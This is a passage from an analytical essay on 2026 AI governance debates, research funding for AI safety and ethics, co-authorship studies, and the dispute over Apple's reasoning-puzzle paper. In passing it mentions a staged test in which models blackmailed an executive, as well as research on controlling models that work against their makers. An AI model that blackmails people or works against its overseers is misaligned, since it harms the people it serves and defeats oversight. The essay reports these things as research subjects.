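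Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic slowed its own work without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long.

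### The replies from Sacks and Trump

David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI chief but still advised Trump, replied the day after the first essay. He wrote that the companies could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing "not to build it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from defective products. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and he called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, a charge he had made against Anthropic before.

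Much of this is reasonable. Nothing in the law stops one company from slowing down, and a chief executive who says his product might wreck the internet should expect people to ask why he is still making it. Sacks was wrong, or at least too early, about liability. In November Amodei wrote that complying with an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued. The two men disagree only about whether lawsuits are enough. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

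The stronger answer to Sacks is that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. Anthropic's six weeks reduce its lead but don't slow its competitors, so another company may build the dangerous system soon after Anthropic would have.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call, but antitrust law makes joint restraint harder. Competitors may each decide to slow down, but they may not simply agree to do so, even for a good reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

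Trump responded by letting the companies police themselves. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. The best argument for this approach is its speed, since the companies accepted outside audits in an afternoon after Congress had argued about AI for more than a year without passing a law. But nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

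### Who should design the oversight?

Dave Karpf, a media scholar who often dissects essays by technology executives, answered on 17 September with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thought Amodei sincere. But he objected that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. He cited Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and had pointed out that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. On this view, the public does not need a new system designed by the industry, because officials are not using the one that already exists.

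Karpf was most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that the comparison fails because banks have to admit supervisors, who are backed by the threat of large fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they would depend on Anthropic if it funded them, and that if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

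Karpf went too far when he wrote that Amodei wants us to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other leading companies, and in November he proposed a law that would let the government block training. Self-regulation describes Trump's accord better. But the November essay doesn't answer Karpf's deeper complaint, that a company's chief executive is still drafting the rules for his own industry.

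Sacks and Karpf have almost nothing in common politically, but they reached some of the same conclusions. Both doubted that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an evaluator, is independent. Both opposed letting the companies design the rules and preferred to hold them liable under existing law, though they would disagree about how aggressively to enforce it. The European Union will test part of their theory from 9 December 2026, when it starts treating software as a product. People will then be able to sue over harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless.

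### Safety advocates who wanted more

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about liability and about letting states go further than federal law, but disagreed mainly with the strategy behind the essays, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Under this strategy, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts talented recruits, then asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, and so encourages others both to adopt its practices and to race. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate".

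Mowshowitz also noticed that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful engineering can make the risks very small. He wrote that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This is an argument about motive, though gentler than Sacks's, and Mowshowitz added that Amodei's claim was partly true.

Some politicians wanted much stronger measures. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who beat Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, called in October for a ban on both superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement. Amodei's proposals would have put him near the cautious end of the debate in 2023, but by the end of 2026 he was near the middle, and critics on both sides thought he had misjudged the danger.

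### Facts and motives

Karpf wrote that one "cannot" read the September essay neutrally. Readers who believe Amodei is the good AI executive will find responsible leadership in it, and those who think he is a huckster will find more salesmanship. This describes the replies fairly accurately, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule, because a good part of the essay consists of claims that are true or false regardless of who wrote them.

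The most important claim is that AI is speeding up AI research. Knowing what share of its research AI does is not enough for a company to tell how much faster the work goes. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also let the company try many more ideas, or smaller if experiments had to wait for scarce chips.

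In November an outside group concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls to slow down, but the finding also supports his claim that development has accelerated. People who accept the number can still disagree about whether it shows that he was right or that he is a hypocrite, and it may well show both.

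Evidence of motive is harder to interpret. Karpf observed in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic went public in November. By the same test Altman looks more worried, because he said that OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers tell companies to list every risk in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what its executives privately believe.

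People sometimes argue about motives instead of facts. Amodei's plan may be sensible if progress is as fast as he says, even if it also makes him richer, but his sincerity won't make it necessary if progress is slower.

### Evidence that stays inside the companies

The best evidence about research speed is inside the companies. In October a friend at Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, citing inside information, that AI would probably beat people at AI research within nine months. Patel called this "a terrible state of affairs" and said that people who really believed it should publish their evidence, according to Hashim and Irwin. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, wrote that month that fully self-improving AI was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Outsiders can examine the mathematical breakthroughs and the test of research ability that he cited, but not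 Anthropic's records of whether people or AI did the research.

METR can measure part of this from outside. It estimates the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and has found that this length doubles in a matter of months. This is good evidence that the models are improving quickly, but weaker evidence of how much a company's research speeds up when thousands of copies work alongside its staff.

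Embedded evaluators could help close this gap, depending on what they are allowed to publish. Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. Under Amodei's plan, they check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, help assess finished models and how the company trains them, and write their own reports. But SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

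A company's rivals would most like to know how much AI speeds up its research, so the company has an ordinary business reason to keep the figure secret. An evaluator could still report that it had seen the records and say whether they supported the company's public statements. That would be useful to anyone who trusts the evaluator, but of little use to Sacks or Karpf, who don't trust METR. Karpf adds that AI safety is a very small world. A company that wanted to persuade them could also admit evaluators its critics had chosen.

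### What the government did

Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who holds Khan's old job at the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks is an outside adviser. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

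Its charter requires it to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", so Sacks's argument against Anthropic became part of its instructions. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, reports that Clayton had already said on CNBC that no American should think a coordinated slowdown is a good strategy. His reason was that "the risk of not being first is high". Amodei also fears that authoritarian states could get ahead, but he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions, so the two disagree partly about the size of the lead.

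By mid-October the force had met and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biosecurity and the danger of losing control of models. Clayton said the report was due within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. It will recommend how agencies can respond with the powers they already have. Michael is to set up a way to report incidents. The White House and China also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised the agreement, although it falls far short of his third step.

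As of early December 2026, no American law required any company to slow down. The accord is voluntary, so the six-week delay, the 14-day wait and the evaluators' access all depend on the companies that agreed to them.

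## Research funding, government institutes and collaboration between the fields

Dave Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic, and critics had been asking the same question about AI research since at least 2023. Safety and ethics researchers rely mostly on different donors, who have become part of the quarrel because it is easier to point out who paid for a conclusion than to show that it is wrong.

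### Two sets of donors

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and field-building (recruiting and training new people). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its plans had grown quickly. In a hiring notice published in the spring, it had expected about $1 billion to cover both AI safety and biological risks. Justen's total of more than $530 million since 2016 must be out of date or incomplete, because the commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million.

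The largest of the new grants, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their makers. They approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He wants to draw top mathematicians into safety work. The head of these programmes says they are hurrying because AI able to transform society may be only a few years away, and because new donors may soon arrive and organizations need to grow now to use that money well.

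Ethics and public-interest groups rely more on long-established American foundations, ten of which made the $200 million pledge of November 2023. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that they would invest the money, but Open Society Foundations wrote in *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* that they "collectively have $200 million invested", so they had probably committed some of it already.

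In October 2025 ten foundations, six of them from the earlier group, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes it as giving people beyond Silicon Valley a stake in AI's future. John Palfrey, who runs the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were too high to "defer decisions to a handful of companies". The programme's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its total may overlap with the earlier group's, so adding the two could count some money twice.

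The foundations spend this money partly through their own programmes and partly through a shared fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the fund's first grants, from May 2026. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, two of the best-known ethics organizations, received $500,000 each. A project led by the research group Data & Society received $3 million to bring people together in public libraries to discuss AI. The first round gave $8 million to named organizations and set aside $10 million for an open call. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was twenty times the $8 million given to named organizations.

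Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, about three-fifths of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2024 and about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026. The ethicists' complaint that safety has more money was true in 2023, and the gap is much wider now, although foundation funding for their work has grown too.

The comparison is rough. Coefficient is not the only safety donor, which makes the gap larger. Humanity AI also supports journalism, the arts and a project at the Council on Foreign Relations, so only part of its money goes to AI ethics. However, many ethics researchers have university salaries, which foundation totals don't include. Safety groups that recruit from AI companies also need far more money per person than university departments do, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to spend more on salaries and computing.

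### How a donor builds a field

In a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the safety field took shape. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as evidence. They trace its formation through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. These support one another, so a student might read a forum, take its career advice, win a prize for an essay, and then do funded research that the same forum discusses. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and government, and bring the community's ideas with them.

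This explains how safety became influential so fast, and why outsiders find it hard to enter the conversation. The people who judge a piece of work may share its premises, its forum and its donor. Any small field has this weakness, which is a good reason to want outside reviewers but does not show that the field's conclusions are wrong. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation deliberately built up molecular biology by paying physicists and chemists to study living things, and the science was sound. Ethics also has its own donors and conferences, though no single donor dominates it as Coefficient dominates safety.

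### The fellows in Congress

Funding became grounds for political attack in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

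Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would protect a few large companies. Two of the companies most likely to benefit, OpenAI and Anthropic, had ties to the donor, Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main funder had invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, applied the distraction argument to Congress, where he thought legislators would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funders have policy interests.

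Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many people it funded did not share its fear of catastrophe. He added that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and give start-ups an advantage. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

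Stretton's complaint seems to hold whatever anyone's motives were, because a citizen reading a senator's bill had no easy way to learn who had paid the adviser.

The charge about motives is weaker. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", and Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. Politico also did not show that any fellow had changed a bill, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

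The better evidence of influence concerned the think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. The Washington Examiner later reported, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff that RAND's analyses informed a coming White House order. If he meant Biden's order of October 2023, the influence did not crowd out other subjects, since that order also dealt with present harms.

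Other outlets described Open Philanthropy's role more harshly. Fortune (2023) wrote that it was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a right-wing outlet, called the donor "left-wing". It soon applied a similar label to a donor on the other side, calling Pierre Omidyar, whose network had joined the 2023 public-interest pledge, a "left-wing megadonor" in a report on his new AI fund (Daily Caller News Foundation). The argument that ethics researchers had used against safety's donors could be used equally well against donors to their own field.

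Levine and Zwetsloot had defended the fellowships by pointing to similar ones, including those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In December 2023, Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI staff in Congress through that association. Open Philanthropy looked less unusual after this report, although the practice as a whole looked worse. Zwetsloot hoped that Congress would one day employ enough of its own experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

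### What governments renamed and cut

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the British summit in November 2023, mainly to test the most advanced models. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on freedom of speech or on bias, a subject safety advocates and ethicists had fought over. Three days earlier the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British institute still did a good deal of safety research. That July it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on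 alignment, the safety camp's central problem. It also studied how well chatbots can change people's political opinions, a question ethicists also care about.

The American changes went further. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US institute, had sent its outside partners a new agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. The new agreement also left out earlier language encouraging partners to find and fix models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth, and dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks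 and biological and chemical weapons.

Universities lost money too. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, announced that it would end grants that did not fit its priorities, such as those on diversity and misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand over the following weeks, many of them for science education. The cancellations followed an October 2024 list, made by Senator Ted Cruz's staff, of more than 3,400 grants that they considered ideological. ProPublica later found that the list included a study of mint plants, flagged partly because the application used the word "diversify". Research on algorithmic fairness is far more exposed to this kind of search than botany is, because it is hard to describe a study of whether hospital software neglects Black patients without using the words that the staff were looking for. In June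 2025 a federal judge ordered several agencies to restore cancelled grants to University of California researchers.

In the American agreement, attacks aimed at one camp clearly cut the other's work. Officials complained about "ideological bias", a complaint about ethics, but removed "AI safety" in the same edit. The loss of work on labelling synthetic content hurt both camps, since both had called for watermarking.

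Over the following months, the safety camp recovered much more than the ethics camp did. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the standards institute to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, which are safety subjects. Safety researchers could continue their work by describing it as national security, but fairness researchers had no equivalent label. This gave safety researchers a practical reason to keep their distance from ethics, whatever they thought of it.

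At least one company had moved toward the same vocabulary well before the officials did. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the site used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Word counts suggest which camp's language a company finds easier to use, but they can mislead, because a company may discuss discrimination under the heading of safety.

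### Who writes papers with whom

Two recent studies try to measure how far apart the research communities are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if it matched only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. They classed authors the same way, by the keywords in all their papers.

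Their main finding is that 83.1% of co-author links join people in the same category. They conclude that the divide is "structural" and that contact between the fields depends on a few people.

Roytburg and Miller's own classification of authors makes their result less striking. Their network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27% were purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within the field. If so, for every link between the fields there are about 2.8 links between safety researchers and 2.1 between ethics researchers, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, stay within a field. This agrees so closely with the overall result only if every link they counted was one of these three kinds, which leaves no place for mixed authors as a category.

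So the calculation either left out the mixed majority or put them in whichever camp they leaned toward. The second is more likely, because without mixed authors there would be no links across the divide. Someone whose papers are all purely about safety can't have shared one with someone whose papers are all purely about ethics. If so, two people who both work on safety and ethics count as insular when they write together if they lean the same way.

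The labels also come from the same papers that create the links. Two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label, so their link counts as staying within a field. To check whether 83.1% was more than chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors. Shuffling also removes this built-in agreement, so the real network was bound to look more divided than the shuffled one.

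The claim that a few people hold the fields together is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author, and on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. For the best-connected 5%, the figures are 88.1% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing many papers with many co-authors, and has little to do with safety or ethics.

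Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% of 4,564 people is only about 46, so removing 100 removes all of them. The share also falls to zero in the shuffled network.

Their measure of distance is more reliable. Only 16.9% of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven links, the gap between pairs in the same field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

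The remaining finding is modest. People tend to write with others who study similar things, and the two fields are somewhat further apart than would be expected by chance. The choice of conferences also matters, because most were for machine learning or language technology, where ethicists who write code are more likely to publish than those who write history.

### Which papers discuss the other field

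The other study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), examines what researchers write about the opposite camp, using 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The ethics half came from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety half came from an earlier collection and the work of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

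A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Papers that score low on both count as disengaged, those that engage without combining count as confrontational, and those that do both count as bridging. Papers that combine the concerns without engaging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, present them side by side without discussing where they conflict.

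By this measure 95.4% of the papers are disengaged, 72 coexist, 59 bridge and 32 confront. The fields differ in the small remainder.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Confront the other field | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Coexist with it | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Bridge the two | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Never refer to it | 75% | 60% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, which fits Häggström's impression that most of the demands for silence come from ethicists. Some of these papers argue that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they do, and others argue that talk of extinction hides present harm. But 26 papers in eight years of conferences is very few, and confrontation can be useful, as when an ethicist shows safety researchers that one of their claims rests on a bad assumption.

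Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, though usually only in passing. Among papers that refer to the other field, nearly the same share bridge the two fields, 4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety.

Much of the 95.4% is ordinary specialization. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. They told the model not to count the use of the other field's methods or topics as engagement unless the paper also discussed that field's positions. A paper on how image classifiers cope with noisy data therefore counts as disengaged, though there is no reason for it to mention Timnit Gebru, and so does an ethics paper that uses safety's techniques without comment.

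The camps argue and cooperate over the same questions, which concern values and politics rather than each other's engineering. About a third of confrontational papers and a third of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. The two groups also have similar shares of papers on teaching models what people want. A bridging paper might use a safety method to give a model values and ask whose values they should be, while a confrontational one might deny that a single set of values could represent everyone. None of the 91 papers in the two groups works on making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers.

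### The trend, and how far to trust the labels

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the language of the two fields' titles and abstracts year by year and found it growing more alike, with safety papers moving toward the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. That is hopeful, but the comparison measures only wording. Both fields now write about the same chatbots, which would make their abstracts more alike even if neither field read the other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that scientists may be using AI tools that make everyone's prose more uniform. They don't report whether bridging papers have become more common.

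The labels are also uncertain. The two researchers checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was fairly weak at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they were persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. This may have corrected real oversights, but the final figures no longer measure agreement between independent judges.

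The check was also uneven, covering all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had classified as disengaged. Even if those 100 had contained no mistakes, an error rate of up to about 3% among the rest would be plausible. That would add up to about 100 papers to the rare groups, which now hold 163. The exact counts of bridging and confrontation could therefore change a good deal, but the main result would hold because more than nine-tenths of the papers would still be disengaged.

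### Hostility or indifference?

In published work, researchers in AI ethics and AI safety ignore each other's fields far more often than they attack them. Three-quarters of ethics papers and three-fifths of safety papers never mention the other field, and fewer than one in a hundred attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a model classify the judgments of particular risks and remedies in the papers that do engage with the other field. It marked 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified and just over 1% as objections.

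People expressed the hostility described in earlier sections in open letters, magazine articles and posts, which neither study covers. Reviewers also remove insults from conference papers. The figures can't distinguish a researcher who never cites the other camp out of contempt from one who has no interest in it. Even so, they support Emily Bender's objection to the word "schism", because much of the distance between the fields can be explained without a quarrel.

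Differences in training and method explain some of the gap between the fields. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that the field needs more evidence from studies of real people, but technical researchers valued such studies less and worked with other disciplines less often. The main obstacle for everyone was a lack of time, money and access to participants. One interviewee complained that "People have this obsession with a single metric." Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference for both fields, so they probably missed researchers with no interest in the other side, and the real gap may be wider.

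The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most direct attempt to bring the two communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Unlike FAccT and AIES, the conference attracts many technical safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but note that its calls for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Donors also support efforts to connect the fields. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports AI safety research, paid for part of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on the study of the two fields.

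Political pressure may have the opposite effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that staying out of the tensions between the fields can protect an institution's funding from political polarization. The American funding cuts of 2025 made this a serious consideration. They leave open whether some donors encourage confrontation and others bridging. Neither study has data on who paid for which paper, so nobody can yet say how much of the separation the two sets of donors caused.

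Indifference does harm even where nobody is hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that some methods for reducing toxic language in chatbots make them treat marginalized groups worse. They also cite a proof that making a system both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer who fixes one problem without reading the other field's work may not notice the damage until a critic points it out.

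## Disputed findings and attempts by opponents to settle them

Safety and ethics researchers mostly ignore each other's papers, but a few findings reach the newspapers, and every camp then uses them in its arguments. Three such findings came out in the summer of 2025. Apple's researchers reported that the latest "reasoning" models failed at simple puzzles, Anthropic reported that models would blackmail an executive in a staged test, and METR reported that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

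### Apple's puzzles

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. By 2025 such models were beating older ones at mathematics and programming, but the questions researchers used to test them may have been in their training data. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by testing models on four puzzles whose size they could control.

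The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size all the models scored close to zero, which the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse". Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most seven-disk towers and almost no eight-disk ones. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and they did no better when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. The researchers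 concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

Posts on social media left out the qualification. One entrepreneur announced that Apple had proved the models "don't actually reason at all", according to VentureBeat. The finding suited anyone who thought that the industry's promises and the safety camp's fears were both exaggerated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has made similar criticisms of neural networks since 1998, called the failure "truly embarrassing" in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to avoid such mistakes. That is a good reason to doubt the models' reliability and not to trust one with a power grid, but it doesn't show that they can't reason, because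 someone who makes a mistake at move 190 has still been reasoning.

The most popular reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, supplied the idea and ran some quick experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the text. The reply objected that a 15-disk solution takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the models could produce at most 64,000 to 100,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle instead, the models nearly always wrote a correct one. The reply also objected to the scoring of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple's team had marked the models wrong for failing to do it.

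According to The Decoder, Lawsen then said the article was a joke and contained errors, and called its success "kind of scary". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus mocked the enthusiasts who were still sharing it and wrote that what Apple had said "still looks to be basically correct".

The objection about River Crossing was correct, though it was made as a joke. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions, and the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The objection about length is much weaker. A 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but the models were failing at eight disks, which takes about 2,550. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let Gemini solve the tower in short stages, it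 still had trouble at around eight disks.

A more mundane explanation is that small mistakes add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will finish five disks in 73% of attempts (0.99³¹) but eight disks in only 8% (0.99²⁵⁵). This looks like a collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that results on a version of the puzzle fit this pattern. Accumulated mistakes probably aren't the full explanation, because Apple's team saw Claude go wrong after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate would not produce.

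According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR argued that the choice between real thinking and rote memory was a false one, because people also rely on learned shortcuts. He also questioned judging a language model without the tools it normally has, such as the ability to run a program.

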